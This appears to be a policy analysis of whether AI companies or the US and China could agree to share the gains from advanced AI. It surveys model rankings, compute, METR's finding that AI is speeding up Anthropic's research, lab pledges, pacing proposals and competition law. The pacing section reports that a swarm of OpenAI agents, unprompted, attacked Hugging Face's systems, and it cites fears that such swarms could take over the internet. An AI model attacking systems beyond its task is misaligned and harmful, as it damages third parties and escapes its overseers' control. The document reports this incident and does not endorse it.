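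O'Keefe sees a related danger in renegotiation, where a party whose position has improved can demand better terms. He suggests making that party pay heavily if the talks fail. A court can collect that payment when the deal is between companies. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage, or a company that has become more powerful than its own government, could break this clause along with the rest of the deal. His tools help parties that still have reason to keep a deal by making it clear and adaptable.

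### Deciding before anyone understands the stakes

A deal that holds could still be a disaster if its signatories misjudged what they were giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Moorhouse fears that people could likewise sell their claims on the resources of a world with advanced AI for too little, and might be unable to earn back what they had lost.

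His safeguards limit the damage, but each also reduces the insurance. The figures below illustrate this for two countries with even odds in the same 10,000-unit contest.

| Terms of the deal | Gain to each side over no deal (units, logarithm) | Gain to each side over no deal (units, square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, always honoured | 4,900 | about 2,450 |
| Winner hands over no more than 10% | about 2,900 | about 1,450 |
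| Even split, with a 10% chance that the winner gets it voided | about 3,280 | about 2,170 |
| Even split, with a 50% chance that it expires before anyone wins | about 610 | about 1,120 |

Expiry dates reduce a deal's value more than any other safeguard considered here, because a deal that lapses before the race ends protects nobody. If utility is logarithmic, a 50% chance of lapsing that early removes seven eighths of the gain.

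Grounds for voiding a deal weaken it less if judges use them rarely. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though not merely because they judged badly. Moorhouse would go further and let a future AI model, agreed on by the parties, decide whether a deal was foolish given what they knew when they signed. But every winner will regret signing and will look for a way to claim that it was a mistake. If the winner also controls the model, it can use the clause to get out of the deal.

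Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the paper, would extend the idea to the whole agreement. The parties would settle only the general principles and trust wiser successors to fill in the terms. This avoids fixing terms before the parties know enough to set them well, but it protects the loser only if those successors are not just the winner's own officials.

Moorhouse suggests that nobody should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Applied to the two countries, such a cap preserves about three fifths of the gain with either curve, because the first tenth of the prize does the most to save the loser from ruin. On these numbers, a cap loses more of the gain than a rarely used voiding clause but less than an even chance of expiry. It also makes the promise easier to keep, because the winner owes 1,000 units instead of 5,000, so a penalty one fifth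 as large is enough to deter it from breaking the deal.

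## Whether a leader has emerged among AI companies, and how they have acted

Courts can hold AI companies to a deal, but whether the companies have a reason to sign one depends on how uncertain the winner still is. In December 2026, Anthropic leads the two best-known public rankings of AI models. Its lead is small, and for nearly three years new models have erased small leads every few weeks or months. It is less clear what the companies have but have not released, and whether AI that helps to build AI will soon make a small lead permanent.

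### Who is ahead

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, with 50. Three weeks later, all three companies had newer models in the index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62, five points above its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third at 60. The top score had risen by seven points, and Google's gap to the leader had narrowed from eight points to five.

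In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on another test, a set of 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. They also found it poor at software engineering.

The research group Epoch AI keeps a longer record, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a common scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. The count tracks models rather than companies, so it may overstate how often one company overtook another. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in 2026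 by 161 points to 160, the company's first lead since 2024, according to ProPakistani.

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place and that Google was closer to the frontier, the level of the most capable models, than at any time since February. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points by 11 November.

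The best scores on Epoch's index rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and early 2026. At that rate, Fable 5's one-point lead was equal to about three and a half weeks of progress. The table uses the same rate to show how far each laboratory was behind the trend at its closest and furthest. It also gives each laboratory's compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI and the processing power they supply. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

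| Laboratory | Smallest and largest lag, 2024 to early 2026 (months) | Compute used at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 ahead to 5.7 behind | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 ahead to 7.2 behind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 to 7.1 behind | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 5.0 to 19.5 behind | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
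| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1.0 to 11.5 behind | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The lags vary so much because a laboratory's lag grows by a month for every month it goes without a release. Anthropic was never ahead of the trend in this period and had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of it. Someone using these figures in February 2026 to pick the leader in November would probably have picked OpenAI or Google.

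Going by Kocherlakota's model, frequent changes of leader should help AI companies keep a deal voluntarily. But the companies have been trading first place in a product ranking, which is far less than a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody has yet seen whether a company with that kind of advantage could be overtaken.

### Compute, researchers and revenue

Estimates of the laboratories' compute are rough. Epoch AI (2026) is least sure about Google DeepMind and Meta, because their parent companies divide chips between AI laboratories, other products and outside customers. It is more confident that the leading laboratories mostly don't own the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, partly from those companies.

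A leader that rents its chips is less secure than one that owns them. Google rents computing capacity to Anthropic but also competes with it, and could keep more of that capacity for itself when a contract ends. Renting also lets a rising company overtake a richer one quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre that belonged to Elon Musk's xAI. Colossus 1 alone has as much computing power as about 300,000 H100 chips. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which collects the rent whether or not its own models succeed. This partly protects SpaceX against losing the race, but the deal also helps a rival to win.

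Access to rented compute increasingly depends on money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the longer trend at about tenfold growth a year for Anthropic and three- to fourfold for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI still had the larger budget, with about $50 billion committed for 2026. If both trends continued, Anthropic would catch up within a year or two.

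Such growth could eventually leave little compute for other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would have about 40% in two and a half years and 80% within five. A company that was behind could then add chips only by outbidding OpenAI and Anthropic. There was still plenty of compute to rent at the end of 2025, so compute does not seem to have made a lead permanent yet, though it could in a few years.

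Researchers who change companies can narrow or widen a lead, because they take what they know with them. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff two years after hiring them, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures are from before Anthropic's rise in the rankings and are consistent with it. The effect of high pay was less obvious. Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages in 2025, but early in 2026 it was further behind than any other laboratory in the table.

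### Whether AI that builds AI will make the lead last

A small lead could become a lasting one if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit in California that tests advanced models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

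METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

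Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and more chips. If the number of chips grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments that use compute. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the work would need to be about 10 times as fast today. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, said about 12 times.

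Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and she considers her figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a rival without equally good internal AI couldn't keep up by hiring, because more people wouldn't let each researcher do ten days' work in a day.

Whether this entrenches Anthropic depends on how fast its rivals are accelerating. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, in which case its lead would grow each year by about six months of progress at the old pace. But METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Rivals are also using AI in the same way. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

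Even if every laboratory speeds up equally, a lead of the same length in time becomes a larger lead in capability. A three-month lead amounted to just under 4 points on Epoch's index at the old pace and would amount to 7.5 at twice that pace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a formula for a frontrunner's odds, under which a lead that gave 75% odds would give 90% if it doubled in size and luck mattered as much as before. In Forethought's 10,000-unit contest, with logarithmic utility, that change in odds would reduce the surplus from a deal from about 8,990 units to about 6,020.

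In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest that AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead rather than to reach a final invention. They cite research finding that such races tend to end in monopolies. They also point out that a company that is behind can sometimes do better, because it can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes.

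The evidence that would help most to settle this is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still.) The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress has not sped up, though Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that it had not, apart from one jump.

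Anthropic's public account was less alarming than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

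METR's visit matters as much for bargaining as its numbers do, because an outsider confirmed an acceleration without revealing how Anthropic achieved it. Rivals can now take a claim of rapid progress more seriously, but they still can't tell how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased models are. METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past and had no similar access to OpenAI's or Google's latest work. So the public evidence supports a lead of weeks or a few months. Rivals could easily close that gap at the pace of 2025, but it would be much harder if the acceleration compounds. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year.

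### What OpenAI promised when it was small

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published a charter promising that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The charter's stated reason was that a race in the final stages might leave no time for precautions.

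OpenAI made this promise before anyone knew who would be ahead, as in an ex ante deal. But it isn't insurance, because the company that is behind gives up the race and is owed nothing in return, and no other laboratory had to promise the same. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to success.

An outsider could argue that the conditions are nearly met. Anthropic leads, describes safety as the company's purpose, and may be within two years of AGI if Cotra's extrapolation is even partly right. OpenAI has kept competing, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month as Fable 5.2. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment, since its managers may think that Anthropic's lead is too small or that their own chances are just as good. In a race this close, two companies could meet the trigger at once, which the charter doesn't cover.

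OpenAI's second early promise was to limit what investors could earn. In March 2019 it created a company that could take outside investment, saying it would need to raise billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit would get everything above the limits, so the cap worked much like a Windfall Clause.

OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%.

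Whether the public lost by this change depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose the old limits let investors and staff take the first $1 trillion of that value. If OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old limits and would now get about $312 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and would now get $2.6 trillion, plus whatever its right to further shares brings. Counting only the 26% stake, the new terms are better for the nonprofit up to a value of about $1.35 trillion and worse above that. They are therefore worse in the case of an enormous windfall, which is the case a sharing deal is meant to cover.

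No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed the Windfall Clause. Anthropic's founders have made a similar commitment as individuals. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Those pledges would redistribute much of the founders' gains if Anthropic won, but they don't bind the company or its other shareholders, and they give its rivals nothing.

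### Slowing down without sharing

The most prominent offer of restraint in 2026 came from the leading company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

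Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators, but the limits on speed would depend on other companies joining.

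OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX was also favourable, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Karpf was more suspicious, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also saw a commercial motive, since a costly race to build the largest models may not appeal to investors. Amodei's wording gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Such an agreement keeps companies in their current order, which benefits the leader.

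Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats the remark and doubts that the proposed measures match the danger.

In November Anthropic nevertheless adopted, on its own, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The 14-day wait is a small concession, but the six-week delay is more serious because it is nearly as long as the median model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index.

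Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company worried about safety has reason to lead because other companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers, and copy them faster from the company in front. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set an example, which makes others race too, and that it could set the example from second place. He thinks Anthropic's record of making sacrifices is mixed.

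Anthropic's conduct fits the models in which a leader is more willing than a laggard to slow down. OpenAI's agreement fits them less well, unless its managers think the two companies are level or the danger is severe. Askell and colleagues list conditions that help competitors cooperate, and several had improved by late 2026. The Hugging Face attack made the shared danger more believable, and embedded evaluators would give each company reason to trust the others. But a company that slows down alone still risks losing customers and falling behind.

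These offers are safety rules, so they would give the losers nothing. Amodei's proposals are good evidence that a leader will accept some delay, but hardly any evidence that it would share what it wins.

### Shares in one another

Some sharing already exists through shareholdings. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights, according to court filings reported by the New York Times. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then. In November 2025, Microsoft, which owned 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

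These stakes protect their owners against backing the wrong laboratory. If Google and Anthropic were the only contestants in the 10,000-unit contest, with even odds and logarithmic utility, Google would value its position at 100 units without a stake. With 14% of Anthropic, it would get about 1,400 units if it lost, and would value its position at about 3,700. Anthropic has no such protection because it owns no comparable part of Google, although it received Google's money early and used it to compete.

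Shares in an AI company have practical advantages over a special treaty between companies. They need no definition of winning, they pay in proportion to the company's success, and company law already protects them. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so anyone who fears that Anthropic will win can buy some. But the price rises as Anthropic's chances improve, so an investor who waits until it is the clear favourite pays for most of the expected victory in advance. Similarly, a late deal offers little to a company that is behind.

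Shares also don't protect against most of what people fear about losing. If Anthropic won, Google's stake would bring it money but no say over what Anthropic did with superintelligence. The stakes cover a few very large firms and their investors rather than the public or other countries. They are also enforceable only if the winner still has to obey courts.

### The law against agreeing

Competition law makes it hard for companies to strike wider deals. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly looks much like an agreement to restrict output.

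Good intentions may not protect companies that agree to limit competition. A US professional society forbade engineers to compete on price, on the ground that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was unsafe. European law can be just as strict about agreements that slow technology down. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

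An ex ante deal in the strict sense might face even more legal trouble. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had fixed prices and split their pooled profits in set proportions, partly because a newspaper with a guaranteed share has less reason to compete. A sharing deal between laboratories would be intended to weaken their reason to compete. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it could meet the same objection.

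Regulators have looked at shareholdings too. In 2024, as part of a case about internet search, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the request in March 2025.

Governments can remove these obstacles. After the Tucson case, Congress passed a law in 1970 that let some struggling newspapers combine their businesses. A similar exemption could cover agreements on the pace of AI. The legal limits Amodei wants would avoid the problem altogether, because companies can obey the same law without agreeing with each other. The Windfall Clause also carries less legal risk than a pact between rivals, since each company could sign it separately and the money would go to the public. Competition law is therefore a better explanation for why laboratories haven't agreed to split the gains among themselves than for why none has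 pledged a share to the public.

### Why the promises weakened

OpenAI kept its profit cap while GPT-4 led Epoch's index, from March 2023 to February 2024, and abandoned it only in 2025, when leads lasted weeks. This is evidence against the idea that companies lose interest in sharing as they pull ahead. The Economist did report in 2023 that the cap would loosen, growing by 20% a year from 2025. In May 2025, Altman told employees that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong companies.

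The need for capital explains the timing better. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and was tripling it again. Investors could choose other laboratories, so they had little reason to accept a limit on their returns from OpenAI.

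In February 2026, before it took the lead, Anthropic also gave up a commitment not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The commitment was a safety rule rather than an offer to share, but the pressure to drop it also came from competition. Anthropic made its new commitments on pacing later that year, when it was in the lead.

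So far, competition has done more than dominance to undo these promises. That is only partly reassuring for anyone hoping for a deal, because a windfall pledge gets more expensive for every company in the race as the windfall gets more likely, whoever is ahead. A company whose revenue has grown tenfold in a year, and whose investors have paid for the profits they expect, would now have to give up something valuable to make a pledge that cost OpenAI's first backers very little in 2019.

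None of these companies has promised its rivals a share, so there has been no test of whether a clear leader would also break a promise to them.

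## Whether a leader has emerged between the United States and China

American AI models have been ahead of Chinese ones since comparisons began. Estimates made in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and some sources give the lead as a percentage, as low as 3%. On broad tests, the lead was probably four to eight months by the summer of 2026, and the evidence since then suggests that it has grown. It is much longer than the few weeks that separate Anthropic from OpenAI, but a country can lead in models without having good odds of winning the contest.

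### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures how many months the best Chinese model lags behind the best American one. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score on its Capabilities Index and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no more than a point higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and never fell below four. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

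Epoch AI later calculated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months between January and May 2026. This is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. However, the calculation used a more lenient rule than before, treating two models as level if the uncertainty in their scores allowed it. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Much of the apparent narrowing since 2025 may therefore come from the change of rule.

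The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had seen, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI scored each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and used the difference to estimate the model's chance of solving the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

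Analysts also commonly express the gap as a difference in scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7% on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Its figure was 9% in May and, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), 6% in June.

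Two more estimates help explain the differences. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found open models trailing closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), uses two indexes to measure the lag of a single model, Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

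| Who measured | Period | How far behind China was | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Index of many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | The same index |
| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public |
| UK AISI, open against closed models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 70 narrow cyber tests |
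| scaling01, on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score |
| scaling01, on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis's index |
| Stanford AI Index | Early 2026 | 2.7% | Public votes |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After September 2026 | About 3% | Performance scores |

### Why the figures disagree

The same gap between two models could be reported as 3% or as eight months, though 3% sounds much smaller. A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. CAISI gave GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 37%. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 20% without changing anything about the models. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points out of nearly 160, or about 5%. At the index's old rate of 15 points a year, those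 8 points represent more than six months of progress.

The leaderboard's 2.7% gap is also hard to interpret. Top ratings on such boards were around 1,500 points in early 2026, so the gap is about 40 points. Under the usual rating formula, that means people preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Two models can be that close in conversation and still be far apart on tasks too hard for most voters to judge. Percentages are still useful for tracking one index over time, and the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure probably reflects real progress on whatever it measures.

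Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend more on the choice of tests than on the units. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about level with two-month-old American models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and included two that developers could not easily train for.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 97% |
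| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (built by CAISI) | 71% | 32% |

The two models are within a few points of each other on the familiar tests and more than 30 points apart on the last three. This may be because Chinese companies train towards well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. The familiar tests may also have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. A US government agency isn't a neutral judge of Chinese technology, but Epoch AI, which has no such tie, reports similar figures.

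Kimi K3's estimated lag differs between the two indexes for much the same reason. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01, and Chinese laboratories are especially good at both. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to hard problems. On Epoch AI's very difficult mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

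These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models that summer because of legal uncertainty. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have generally published quickly and spent less time on safety tests. If the true lead differs from the public one, it is therefore more likely to be longer than shorter.

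The private and cyber tests are the better guide for a deal over power, because a decisive strategic advantage would come from doing new and difficult things, such as inventing better AI or disabling a rival's defences. Easier skills matter more for who earns money from AI, and China is doing well there. In the month to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

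### Two releases that moved expectations

Twice in two years, a Chinese release has changed opinions of the race far more than it changed the measured gap. The first was DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released on 20 January 2025 that worked through problems step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, only four months after OpenAI had shown the first version of o1. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

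Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Two to three years is too high by Epoch AI's measure, on which the lag never exceeded 14 months. The lag of two to three months didn't last, and by the end of 2025 it was back to about eight months. CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and in November that Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the best from China so far but still behind.

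When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American officials and executives were comfortable with estimates that the United States led China by six to twelve months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given that range in May for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In votes on a public leaderboard, Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. On 17 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone.

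A week later, the British and American testing centres published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

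The centres also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best Chinese model of a month earlier had not come close on average. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so it can't establish how far behind Kimi K3 was in general. But it shows that a model can match the frontier at web design and still be far behind at hacking, which matters more to a government.

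Both episodes look like the overreaction to weak evidence that Augenblick and colleagues found in markets. They also briefly improved the prospects for a deal. If American officials had put their country's odds of winning at 90% before Kimi K3 and 80% after it, and China had shared both estimates, the surplus in Forethought's contest would have risen from about 6,000 units to 8,400. Officials who want a deal might therefore benefit from proposing one in the weeks after the next surprise.

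### Chips, electricity, money and people

China's weakest point is compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share has been falling. Five American companies owned over 70%. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, so Chinese companies together had about 1 million, well below what OpenAI alone was using.

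The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, which would add about a tenth to China's total. Nobody has published a comparable figure for rented chips. They may matter more than smuggled ones, although American rules have restricted such rentals since November.

Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of China's AI computing power, at least by the chips' advertised speed, partly because official Nvidia sales had stopped. The consultant Paul Triolo says in a report carried by Egypt Independent that Chinese chipmakers still can't produce enough because American restrictions also limit the equipment they need to expand. Washington has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations old. Beijing has given some companies conditional permission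 to buy it but has not formally opened the market to it, since imports weaken the case for buying Chinese chips.

Given all this, it is surprising that Chinese models are only months behind. One reason is that Chinese companies train models efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the computation used for GPT-5 (the GPT-5 figure is speculative), yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 5 points lower. Following is also easier than leading, and Chinese companies have trained on the outputs of American models. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing so, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think this doesn't fully explain why the gap is so small.

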